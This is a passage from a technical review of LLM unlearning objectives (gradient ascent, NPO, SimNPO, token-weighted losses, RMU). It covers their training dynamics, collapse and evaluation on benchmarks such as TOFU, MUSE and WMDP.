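Each update also raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of these tokens gains most. This may be why collapsed models often repeat themselves. *Distribution Preference Optimization* gives an example in which a model trained with gradient ascent and a retain term answers a question about an author's award with "Sorry" and the word "Christmas" repeated over and over.

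Zhang and colleagues evaluated gradient ascent after every update on TOFU's 1% split. Forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. On the 5% and 10% splits, measured forget quality stayed below 0.05, but they evaluated those runs only once per epoch and could have missed a higher peak. They also found no pattern in the best stopping step across tasks.

### Diverging logits, weights and gradients

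Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, worked out what unlimited ascent does inside a feedforward network. If the loss grows without limit, so do the logits, because $-\log p_y$ can become arbitrarily large only if some logit pulls arbitrarily far ahead of the correct one. The logits are the product $W a$ of the final layer's weights $W$ and the activations $a$ entering it. This leaves two possibilities:

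- If the activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit.
- If the activations do not stay bounded, the gradient must reach arbitrarily large values. Its size is the length of $p - e_y$ times the length of $a$, and the first factor no longer shrinks to zero.

Garg and colleagues also show that the instability can spread back from the final layer to earlier ones.

The proof covers plain feedforward networks under pure gradient ascent. A language model normalises its activations before the output layer, so if that layer is frozen, the logits are bounded and the loss cannot become infinite. The measurements are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. Garg and colleagues ran gradient difference for 1,000 steps on TOFU's 10% split with Phi-1.5, which has about 1.3 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains a small correction $AB^\top$.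 The gradient norm reached about $10^5$.

Their remedy is to replace the correction with $\phi(AB^\top)$, where $\phi$ is a bounded function, either tanh or a sine, applied to every entry. This keeps every entry between −1 and 1, however long the run lasts. With the sine version, the gradient norm stayed between 10 and 100 and the updates stabilised after roughly 300 steps. Forget quality ended at 0.94, compared with about $10^{-15}$ for ordinary LoRA, and model utility ended at 0.52, compared with 0.28. The method has to act on an added correction, because applying $\phi$ to the original weights would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

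A bound on the weights limits how much a run can change the model, but it doesn't ensure that the result is close to the retrained reference. On MUSE's News corpus, the sine version scored 5.2 on knowledge of the forget set, compared with 33.1 for the reference, and 42.1 on retained knowledge, compared with 55.0.

### Adding a retain term

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, writes gradient difference as a weighted mixture with a coefficient $c$, which gives the update direction

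$$c\, g_r - (1 - c)\, g_f,$$

where $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the retain and forget gradients and the optimiser moves against this direction. Setting $c = 1$ gives ordinary training on the retain set, $c = 0$ gives gradient ascent, and $c = 0.5$ gives standard gradient difference.

The retain term usually delays the fall in the retain score and makes it shallower. But the original model already fits the retained text well, so $g_r$ starts small and becomes large only after the forget updates have worsened that fit. By then $g_f$ may be much larger. The combined loss still has no minimum as long as the model can keep lowering $\log p$ on the forget set while its retain loss stays finite.

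*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) studies small movements around the original weights to derive a threshold at which ascent on the forget set outweighs descent on the retain set. This happens when the interaction between the forget and retain examples is strong enough relative to a stabilising quantity that the paper calls coherence. The threshold also depends on the batch size and the relative sizes of the two sets. A retain term that keeps one run stable may therefore fail with a different forget set.

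Normalised gradient difference (NGDiff) resets $c$ at every step according to the lengths of the two gradients, so that the larger one cannot dominate the update. The survey reports that NGDiff gave 40% higher model utility than standard gradient difference on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, with comparable forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues showed the limits of a fixed retain term in a synthetic task with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Over 2,000 steps, the model trained with gradient difference kept drifting away from the retrained reference on the retain examples. The model trained with NPO and the same retain term drifted slowly and then levelled off.

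### Negative preference optimisation

NPO starts from DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected one. Let $r$ be the current probability of the forget answer divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta > 0$ controls how quickly the push fades. Unlike $\log p$, this loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is gradient ascent's multiplied by

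$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta} + 1}.$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $w = 1$ and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. The table shows what happens as the answer's log-probability, measured in nats, falls. A fall of 10 nats makes the answer about 22,000 times less likely.

| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 nat | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
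| 10 nats | 1 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| 20 nats | 1 | 0.24 | below 0.00000001 |
| 50 nats | 1 | 0.013 | practically 0 |

A smaller $\beta$ keeps the weight near 1 for longer, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Suppose that an update with weight 1 always lowers the answer's log-probability by 1 nat. Gradient ascent then takes 10 steps to lower it by 10 nats, and NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ takes about 14. Lowering it by 50 nats takes 50 steps with gradient ascent and about 760 with NPO, and lowering it by 100 nats takes 100 and roughly 110,000. The two methods therefore progress at similar rates while the model is losing the answer, but NPO is far slower afterwards.

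Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. They measured $D(t)$, the total change in the model's raw outputs on $n$ forget examples after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. For gradient ascent, $D(t)$ lies between two constant multiples of $\eta t/\sqrt{n}$. For NPO it lies between two curves of the form

$$C\sqrt{n}\, \log\left(\frac{c\, \eta t}{n} + 1\right),$$

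which share the constant $C$ but have different values of $c$. Gradient ascent thus moves away from the original model in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion to its logarithm. Zhang and colleagues describe the progression towards collapse as exponentially slower.

The proof requires the forget examples to be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than input dimensions. The lengths of the input vectors and the size of the initial weights must lie within fixed limits. The inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, so that an update on one example barely affects the others. Training uses plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of at most 1 for NPO.

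These conditions remove much of the difficulty of language models, in which facts share weights and interfere with one another. The theorem also leaves out retained examples, so it bounds how fast the model changes on the forget set but not how much other knowledge that change destroys. The TOFU experiments also used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This partly cancels a uniform reduction in the gradient, although NPO's weight still changes the balance between examples and between the forget and retain terms.

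In practice, NPO produces flatter curves. Zhang and colleagues found that its forget quality rose over several epochs and then held steady. But the slower forget term cannot protect retained knowledge on its own, as *Distribution Preference Optimization* shows with results on TOFU's 10% split, averaged over five random seeds at the epoch with the best forget quality.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
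|---|---|---|
| Original model | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| Gradient difference | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Adding the retain term to gradient ascent kept utility from collapsing but did not improve forget quality. Switching from gradient ascent to NPO improved forget quality but left utility close to zero. Adding the retain term to NPO improved both. When Zhang and colleagues raised the retain term's weight from 0 to 5, utility rose steadily, while forget quality peaked at a weight of about 2. They suggest that the retain term preserves usual sentence patterns, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, as the retrained reference model does.

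### SimNPO and the problem of the starting point

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in NPO, which is that it measures progress relative to the original model. Every answer starts with a weight of 1, however well the model knew it, so the weighting does not restrain the early updates. Later, NPO keeps pushing the model further from the original even on answers the original barely knew, which leaves strongly memorised answers less thoroughly unlearned.

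Answer length adds to the problem because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers. If a 50-token answer and a five-token answer each fall by 10 nats in log-probability, NPO gives them the same weight, even though the typical token's probability falls by 18% in the first and 86% in the second.

SimNPO removes the original model from the formula and corrects for length. With $P = p^{1/|a|}$, the length-adjusted probability used in TOFU, its simplest form is

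$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + P^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad w = \frac{1}{|a|} \cdot \frac{2P^{\beta}}{P^{\beta} + 1}.$$

With $\beta = 2.5$ and ignoring the factor $1/|a|$, an answer with $P = 0.95$ starts with a weight of 0.94 and one with $P = 0.5$ with 0.30. The method thus gives less weight, from the first step, to answers to which the model assigns low probability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) still uses gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO as baselines.

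The results for SimNPO conflict. On TOFU's 5% split, Fan, Liu and colleagues found that SimNPO gave better forget quality than NPO and matched the retrained reference more closely on strongly memorised examples. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* found lower forget quality for SimNPO (0.0001) than for NPO (0.05) on the same split with Llama-2-7B. SimNPO also retained more and forgot less in that comparison, with an extraction strength of 0.68 on retained answers and 0.20 on forget answers, against 0.58 and 0.11 for NPO.

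### Weighting individual tokens

An answer contains tokens that carry the fact and tokens that only hold the sentence together. NPO gives them all one weight, so losing a single name can weaken the push on the whole answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, proposed weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives each token its own weight $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Because

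$$p^{\alpha}\, \nabla \log p = \frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla p^{\alpha},$$

WGA in effect minimises $p^{\alpha}/\alpha$, which cannot fall below zero. With $\alpha = 5$, the value the researchers chose for TOFU's 5% split, a token has a weight of 0.59 at a probability of 0.9, 0.03 at 0.5, and 0.00001 at 0.1. Each token nearly stops contributing once its own probability has dropped, regardless of the rest of the answer, so the forget curve should flatten. The same researchers also tested token-wise NPO (TNPO), which applies NPO's weight to each token separately.

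The table gives their final results on the 5% split with Llama-2-7B. The first two columns show extraction strength. Every method included a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text.

| Method | Retained answers | Forget answers | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| TNPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
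| WGA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Both token-weighted methods forgot more than NPO and retained far more. These results depend on more than the loss function, though. NPO's retained extraction strength was 0.17 here but 0.58 in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, on the same split and model. The two studies used different retain terms and tuning, and the second selected from ten checkpoints.

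That paper separates two reasons for giving a token more weight. Saturation weighting concentrates on tokens the model has not yet forgotten, using $p/(p + \tau)$ with $\tau = 1$. Importance weighting concentrates on tokens that carry the meaning, such as "Karachi" and "Cambridge" in an answer about where an author studied. To test importance weighting, the researchers labelled every token in TOFU's answers by hand, with four people reviewing each example, and gave important tokens a fixed weight of 0.7 and the others 0.3.

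The paper concludes that saturation works better overall than the alternative, with higher retention but slightly less complete forgetting. But in its table of extraction strengths for the 1% split, which it used to test a combination of the two, saturation has lower retention and more complete forgetting.

| Weighting | Phi-1.5, retained | Phi-1.5, forget | Llama-2-7B, retained | Llama-2-7B, forget |
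|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Both multiplied | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

Here, saturation weights led to more forgetting but less retention than importance weights, so the ranking may depend on the settings. Multiplying the two weights together gave the best retention in both models.

Labelling important tokens by hand is impractical for real forget sets. The researchers found that these tokens tended to have low probabilities, so they replaced the labels with $(1 - p)^{\beta}$. Saturation weighting favours high-probability tokens, so they replaced it with $p^{\beta}$, which is WGA's formula. Raising $\beta$ in either formula improved retention but weakened forgetting. Weighting single tokens generally gave a better balance than weighting whole answers or batches. Smooth weights also worked better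 than using some tokens fully and ignoring the rest.

Their final method, SatImp, multiplies the two:

$$w = p^{\beta_1}(1 - p)^{\beta_2}.$$

With SatImp's TOFU settings of $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight peaks at $p = 5/6$. A token with $p = 0.99$ gets about a seventh of the maximum weight, and one with $p = 0.1$ gets almost none. SatImp therefore gives little weight to tokens that are nearly certain, which are often grammatical filler, and to tokens the model has already forgotten.

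On the 5% split with Llama-2-7B, SatImp's extraction strength was 0.69 on retained answers and 0.003 on forget answers, close to WGA's 0.66 and 0.0002. On WMDP, SatImp lowered biology accuracy from 65% to 25%, the level of guessing, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 59% to 32%. A weight that fades for forgotten tokens can still allow heavy loss of other knowledge before it fades. NPO kept MMLU accuracy at 56% but left biology accuracy at 53%.

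### Representation misdirection

RMU doesn't use the probability of the answer. It changes the activations that the model computes at a chosen layer while reading forget text:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i(\theta) - c\,u \rVert^2\right],$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector at position $i$, $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its scale. The loss reaches its minimum when every activation equals $c\,u$. Its gradient with respect to $h_i$ is proportional to the remaining distance, so the push is strongest when the activations are far from the target and fades as they approach it.

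RMU therefore has a natural stopping point, but the model at that point does not match the retrained reference. A model that had never seen the forget text would process it as ordinary unfamiliar text rather than turn it into a random vector. RMU also affects the forget score indirectly, because later layers must turn the altered activations into an answer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried RMU at three depths of Llama-2-7B and found that a middle layer worked better than an early or late one. Targeting a late layer made the run unstable, and some settings of $c$ moved the model away from forgetting.

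### The gradient effect

Final scores don't reveal when an objective does its damage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced the gradient effect, or G-effect, to estimate the influence of each update. For an unlearning objective $L$, with $g_f$ and $g_r$ as before, the forget and retain effects at step $t$ are

$$e_f(t) = g_f \cdot \nabla L, \qquad e_r(t) = g_r \cdot \nabla L,$$

with every gradient taken at the current weights. An update $-\eta \nabla L$ changes the two losses by approximately $-\eta e_f$ and $-\eta e_r$. A strongly negative $e_f$ thus predicts forgetting, while an $e_r$ of zero or above predicts no loss of retained performance.

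For gradient ascent, $\nabla L = -g_f$. If $g_f = (2, 1)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$, then $e_f = -5$ and $e_r = -3$, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the forget loss by about 0.05 and the retain loss by about 0.03. If $g_r$ were $(1, -2)$ instead, it would be at right angles to $g_f$, and the predicted rise in retain loss would be zero. A dot product is a sum over weights, so adding up the terms for a single layer gives that layer's contribution.

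Wang, Zhou and colleagues followed several objectives for about 60 steps on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B. For gradient ascent, the effects on targeted and retained knowledge both fell sharply between steps 20 and 40, reaching about $-3.5 \times 10^5$, and the damage to retained knowledge matched or exceeded the forgetting. Before step 20, forgetting could outweigh the damage. The effects later returned towards zero because further damage had slowed, but the earlier losses remained. Layers 1 to 11 contributed far more than the middle and deep layers. The output layer's effect stayed large until the end, which fits Garg and colleagues' finding that the instability begins there.

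The factor $1/p$ in $\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, the proposed cause of the enormous gradients, cannot produce them without growth inside the network. The factor exceeded $10^{17}$ around step 30, but $\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$, so at the logits their product never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ in length. The factor does explain why forgotten tokens still contribute to the gradient at full strength.

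The other objectives produced different patterns:

- **WGA.** With $\alpha = 0.5$, the effects reached only about −1,000, and the retained damage was much smaller than the forgetting.
- **NPO.** The effects were smaller still and faded sooner, while the average weight fell rapidly from 1 towards 0. With $\beta$ at 1 or 2, forgetting outweighed the damage. NPO tended to give more weight to examples that did little harm to retained knowledge, but those examples often contributed little to forgetting too.
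- **TNPO.** Forgetting remained strong while the retained effect stayed close to zero.
- **RMU.** Forgetting came at a similar cost to retained knowledge, much as with gradient ascent.
- **Replacement answers.** Training the model to give a new answer to each forget question caused forgetting only in the early steps. Later updates could restore the old answers, so the forget score might fall and then rise again.

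None of these objectives avoided damage to what the model was meant to retain over the whole run. Among the retain terms tested with NPO, penalising changes in the model's predictions protected better than ordinary training on retained text. A term that held internal activations in place gave erratic results.

The size of the G-effect is a poor measure of how far a run moves the weights. Gradient ascent's values were thousands of times larger than NPO's, but the researchers clipped large gradients and used AdamW, both of which reduce differences in step size. Comparing forgetting with damage within one method is safer, though AdamW still moves the weights in a somewhat different direction from the plain gradient that the formula assumes.

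The estimate is also only a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight slope. The next term in the expansion is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L^\top H\, \nabla L,$$

where $H$ describes how the loss curves. This term grows with the square of the step, so the approximation is least reliable when gradients explode. For the same reason, a G-effect calculated at the original weights cannot forecast a whole run. Wang, Zhou and colleagues recalculate it at successive steps, and they acknowledge that it leaves out curvature.

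The dot product can accurately estimate the change in loss for small steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared a similar dot product with the actual change in loss after one update. The squared correlation was close to 1 for DPO and for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. They didn't report this check for gradient ascent near collapse, where the estimate would be least likely to be accurate.

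They then used the dot product to study which answers NPO moves a model towards, since its loss specifies no replacement answer. They trained two small Llama models for 70 steps on TOFU's 5% split and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. At every checkpoint, they found that the next update would make the final model's answers more likely. This suggests that NPO moves a model steadily towards particular new answers instead of only spreading probability away from the old ones.

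## The stages of an unlearning run

An appendix to *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* divides a run into three stages. In the unlearning stage, the model quickly forgets the forget set and some knowledge it should keep. In the stabilisation stage, it regains part of the knowledge it should have kept, while the forget score stays low. In the collapse stage, forgetting intensifies again, and most of what the model then loses is knowledge it should keep.

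### Signals at the boundaries

The researchers ran gradient difference on TOFU for five epochs, or about 15 steps on the 1% split, 65 on the 5% split and 125 on the 10% split. With ordinary gradient difference, the loss and gradient curves fluctuated heavily. Distinct stages emerged when the researchers trained on only part of each answer, using a rule called BottomK. BottomK ranks the answer's tokens by the probability the model gives them and keeps only a fixed fraction with the highest probabilities. The updates then concentrate on tokens the model still knows, so BottomK is similar to saturation weighting but cruder.

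Sharp changes in the gradient mark the boundaries between the stages. The training loss holds steady through unlearning and stabilisation, then falls continuously during collapse. (Gradient difference minimises this loss, so it falls when the model's predictions on the forget set get worse.)

The loss is logarithmic, which is probably why it looks flat while the model is forgetting fastest. Cutting a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.05 is enough to change the answer, but it lowers the log-probability by only about 3 nats. A further cut to $10^{-20}$ lowers it by another 43. The training loss is therefore a better indicator of collapse than of when the model forgot.

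This evidence comes from only one objective, one token-selection rule and one benchmark, and BottomK gave worse results than smooth weighting. The researchers also named the stages after comparing the training curves with the model's scores, so the names describe those runs and aren't predictions about new ones. The learning rate may have shaped the curves too, because it rose during the first epoch and fell for the rest of the run. That schedule could partly explain a slow start or a calm middle, but a late collapse is harder to explain this way because the learning rate was already falling by then.

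### Flat, gradual and abrupt decline

*CE-U* (Yang, 2025) gives scores for each epoch at two learning rates, for two models and all three TOFU splits. Its method, cross-entropy unlearning, trains the model towards its own current predictions with the correct token removed. This pushes down the correct token in proportion to that token's probability, so the push starts strong and fades, whereas in gradient ascent it starts weak and grows. Yang used no retained text in training. The batch size was 32, so an epoch ranges from one or two steps on the 1% split to 12 or 13 on the 10% split.

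The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives the average answer probability on the forget set, then on the other fictitious authors.

| Learning rate | Epoch | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| | 3 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.76 |
| | 5 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.41 |
| | 6 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
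| | 8 | 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.005 / 0.019 |
| | 10 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.09 / 0.45 | 0.001 / 0.005 |
| $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.43 / 0.44 |
| | 2 | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| | 3 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.005 / 0.004 |
| | 5 | 0.29 / 0.73 | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.0008 / 0.0006 |

At the lower rate, scores on the 1% split stay flat for six epochs, or at most a dozen updates. For the smaller Phi model, they stay flat for all ten epochs. The scores are flat because unlearning has hardly begun, not because the model has reached a stable state. They decline gradually on the 5% split but collapse on the 10% split, where model utility falls from 0.57 at epoch 5 to 0.40 at epoch 6 and 0.19 at epoch 7.

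Each of these changes happens earlier at the higher rate. The 1% split now declines gradually, and model utility on the 10% split drops from 0.55 to 0.06 in the second epoch.

A higher learning rate changes the trajectory as well as its speed. On the 5% split, the forget probability reaches 0.41 at epoch 6 with the lower rate and at epoch 3 with the higher one, but the retained probability at that point is 0.77 with the lower rate and only 0.49 with the higher one. The higher rate is 20 times the lower one, yet it only halved the number of epochs needed.

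Two of the broken models pass TOFU's test of forgetting. The one trained at the higher rate on the 10% split reaches a forget quality of 0.72 at epoch 2, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, although its model utility is already down to 0.06. An epoch later, its forget quality is $3 \times 10^{-10}$. The Phi model has a forget quality of 0.08 and a utility of zero. Both models seem to have briefly produced truth ratios similar to the retrained reference's as they collapsed.

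Each column in these tables may combine results from several runs. The figure captions describe the plotted points as "different settings of total epochs", which suggests that Yang trained a separate model for each length. The Phi results on the 10% split at the higher rate also suggest this. The forget probability is 0.003 at epoch 3, 0.10 at epoch 4 and 0.00002 at epoch 5, and the retained scores rebound and fall with it. A model trained in a single run without any retained text would have no obvious way to relearn those answers. If the models were separate, the tables still show how the outcome depends on the length of training, but some of the change from one epoch to the next is variation between runs.

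Average scores also hide differences between questions. Yang gives sample answers about a fictitious geologist, Hina Ameen, from the 5% split after nine epochs at the lower rate. The model answers that it isn't sure when asked about her writing style, gives two made-up titles on marine biology when asked for her books, and repeats "Honorable member" over and over when asked where she was born. Model utility at that epoch is still 0.61. Some answers had therefore become gibberish while others were still fluent, and averaging across questions makes the change look gradual.

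### A late jump in speech recognition

In *Go Beyond Your Means*, Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025) saw a much sharper change in Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model that they tried to make unable to transcribe one chosen speaker. They measured the word error rate, the percentage of words transcribed wrongly, which should rise for that speaker and stay low for everyone else. Their method, OrthoGrad, removes from each forget update any component along the gradient of a retained example in the current batch.

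The speaker's error rate stayed fairly stable at first and then jumped near the end of the run, often rising from below 60% to above 80% within one epoch. Training was set to stop at 75%, but the final models averaged an error rate of 96% across five speakers, compared with 11% before unlearning.

The error rate on the general test recordings rose only from 11% to 14%, so the jump was not a general collapse. In the same experiment SCRUB, which trains a model to diverge from its original outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere, ended at 100% error on every set of recordings. A sudden change in the forget score can therefore accompany either selective forgetting or a general loss of ability, and the retain score is needed to tell them apart.

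Shamsian and colleagues conclude that the stopping threshold matters little, since nearby thresholds select much the same model. That holds when evaluations are an epoch apart, but it doesn't show what a model partway through the jump would look like. The measure may also exaggerate the jump. Like ROUGE, it changes only when the model's top choice changes. Whisper also tends to add invented words when it fails, and these count as extra errors.

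### Which knowledge goes first

Retained knowledge does not all decline together. The next table follows ROUGE scores for Llama-2-7B on the 10% split at Yang's lower learning rate.

| Epoch | Forget set | Other fictitious authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
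| 8 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The model's performance on the other fictitious authors declines along with its performance on the forget set almost from the start. Its performance on real authors and world facts stays steady until about epoch 5, when it already gets roughly half of the wording wrong on the other fictitious authors. Someone who tracked only real authors and world facts would have noticed the damage several epochs late.

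A fact also seems to last longer when the retain set covers it. Ji, Liu and colleagues, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, show answers from a model trained to forget a document about Isaac Newton, using gradient ascent and a penalty for changing its predictions on retained documents. The retained documents covered Aristotle but not the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After one epoch, the model still gave correct birth details for all three people. After five, it declined to answer about Newton and Hinton but still answered correctly about Aristotle. After ten, all three answers turned into repetitions of "Christmas", although the one about Aristotle still began with the right year. These are selected answers to three questions, so they don't measure how common this order is.

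*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* suggests that a model loses the wording of a text before it loses the facts. Across 16 evenly spaced mixtures of the original and unlearned weights, verbatim memorisation on MUSE fell first as the unlearned share rose, and knowledge memorisation fell later. On other tests, word overlap with the forgotten answers likewise improved earlier and more smoothly than forget quality. The researchers describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

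Results from actual training are compatible with this order, although these mixtures are not themselves stages of a training run. On DUSK, gradient ascent removed too much of the deleted document's wording but too few of its facts. On Yang's 5% split at the lower rate, ROUGE on the forget set fell from 0.98 to 0.44 by epoch 6, when forget quality was still only $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

The order may reflect the tests more than how a model stores knowledge. Reproducing a passage requires a long series of correct tokens, whereas a MUSE question often needs a single word. If each token has a 98% chance of being right, a two-token answer is correct 96% of the time, but a 100-token passage only 13% of the time. Slight, uniform damage would therefore spoil recitation long before it spoiled short answers. Forget quality lags for a separate reason: its p-value becomes a strict criterion with hundreds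 of questions.

### Pretrained and newly taught facts

TOFU's fictitious authors also differ from real ones in that the model learned about them in a brief round of fine-tuning just before unlearning. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested whether learning facts this way makes them easier to remove. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answer questions about images as well as text. They compared real faces and landmarks that the models knew from pretraining with invented people and landmarks that they taught the models by fine-tuning.

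They then ran NPO on each group with the same settings and measured accuracy on image questions relative to the score before unlearning. In both models, accuracy on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch, while accuracy on the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap narrowed when they averaged over eight methods, because some methods caused little forgetting and others made the model collapse.

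Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If fine-tuning added the unwanted facts, reversing that update removes them and restores the earlier model at no cost to anything it knew. Pretrained facts have no earlier model to return to. Suppose that the score on those facts must fall by $\gamma$ and that moving the weights by one unit of distance changes it by at most $K$. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that moving a distance $d$ improves retained performance by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. When $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$, the loss of retained performance is at least

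$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

The argument is weak because its penalty applies to movement in every direction. A model with billions of weights may have many directions that hardly affect retained knowledge, and assuming otherwise presupposes most of the conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is strong. Their measured curves support a difference in speed better than the inequality supports an unavoidable loss of retained knowledge.

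Reversing the fine-tuning would not work for TOFU either, because the same fine-tuning taught the model about all 200 authors, and reversing it would remove the ones to be kept along with the ones to be forgotten. That the model had only newly learned about them may be part of the reason performance on the other fictitious authors fell so early in Yang's results. But those authors also resemble the forget set in subject and style, and the results cannot separate the two influences.

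This difference in speed affects results on benchmarks that fine-tune the target facts into the model, such as TOFU and MUSE. A number of steps that removes a fictitious author may leave a real one largely intact, so a training length tuned on TOFU may be too short for a deployed model. An early, steep fall in the forget score may also reflect how recently the model learned the facts rather than how well the method works. TOFU's retain score may fall before the model loses much of its older knowledge, because three of its nine components are measured on fictitious authors. WMDP and RWKU avoid these distortions because they start from released models.

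The size of the effect in text-only models is uncertain. Chew and colleagues used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning, and updating all the weights might give different curves. A lower score on image questions can also mean that the model no longer recognises the picture. With RMU, Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about real subjects fell from 89% to 2% when the question came with an image, but only from 86% to 84% when it named the subject in words.

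### What happens to the prompt at collapse

A collapsed model produces the same kind of nonsense whatever the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* traces this to a loss of influence by the prompt. Its method, UNPACT, deletes one token from the prompt at a time and checks how much the probability of the model's answer changes. The contribution of token $x_i$ to an answer $y$ is

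$$C(x_i, y) = \mathrm{LP}(x, y) - \mathrm{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y),$$

where $\mathrm{LP}$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and $x \setminus \{x_i\}$ is the prompt without that token.

If the correct answer to "When did Samuel Paty get killed?" has an average log-probability of −0.2 after the full question and −4.2 after the question without "Paty", the name contributes 4. A collapsed model might instead write a row of dots, which would be about as likely with any word missing, so every word's contribution would be close to zero. The researchers found this pattern in the cases of collapse they examined, where the output did not depend on any of the tokens in the prompt.

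A milder version appears in models that have forgotten without collapsing. The researchers compared the most influential prompt tokens before and after unlearning, using six methods. On MUSE's news questions, these tokens stayed largely the same in 70% of cases where the model still answered correctly and 35% where it had forgotten. The difference was much smaller on WMDP, at 24% versus 18%.

Drawing the model's attention to the lost keywords often brought the answer back. The researchers added a sentence such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern" and recovered 51% of the forgotten answers on news, 31% on the Harry Potter books and 54% on WMDP. They tried several combinations of keywords for each question, which makes a lucky guess more likely, particularly when there are only four options. Even so, the results suggest that part of the forgetting before collapse happens because the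 model fails to use the question, while the knowledge is still in its weights.

UNPACT measures a token's effect on the output. It does not measure anything inside the model, including the attention weights, which control how much each position in a transformer draws on the others. The finding that a collapsed model "ignores" its prompt therefore does not show which layers fail, or whether the information is lost early or never reaches the output.

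The researchers attribute collapse to a loss that penalises every token in the forget text, including common words such as "when" and "get". This is plausible, but they support it with examples rather than a run that leaves those words unpenalised. SatImp gives little weight to most grammatical filler but still badly damaged general knowledge on WMDP, so reducing the penalty on such words does not by itself prevent heavy damage.

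### Whether one sequence fits every run

Collapse comes after forgetting almost by definition, since gibberish contains no forbidden answers. The more informative claims in the three-stage account are that selective forgetting comes before collapse and that retained knowledge recovers between the two.

There is good evidence for a selective period, but it depends on the settings. The speech model had one, and so did Yang's Llama model on the 5% split at the lower learning rate. At the higher rate on the 10% split, the forget and retained probabilities were already nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.44, by the first evaluation, so any selective period would have had to begin and end within 13 updates.

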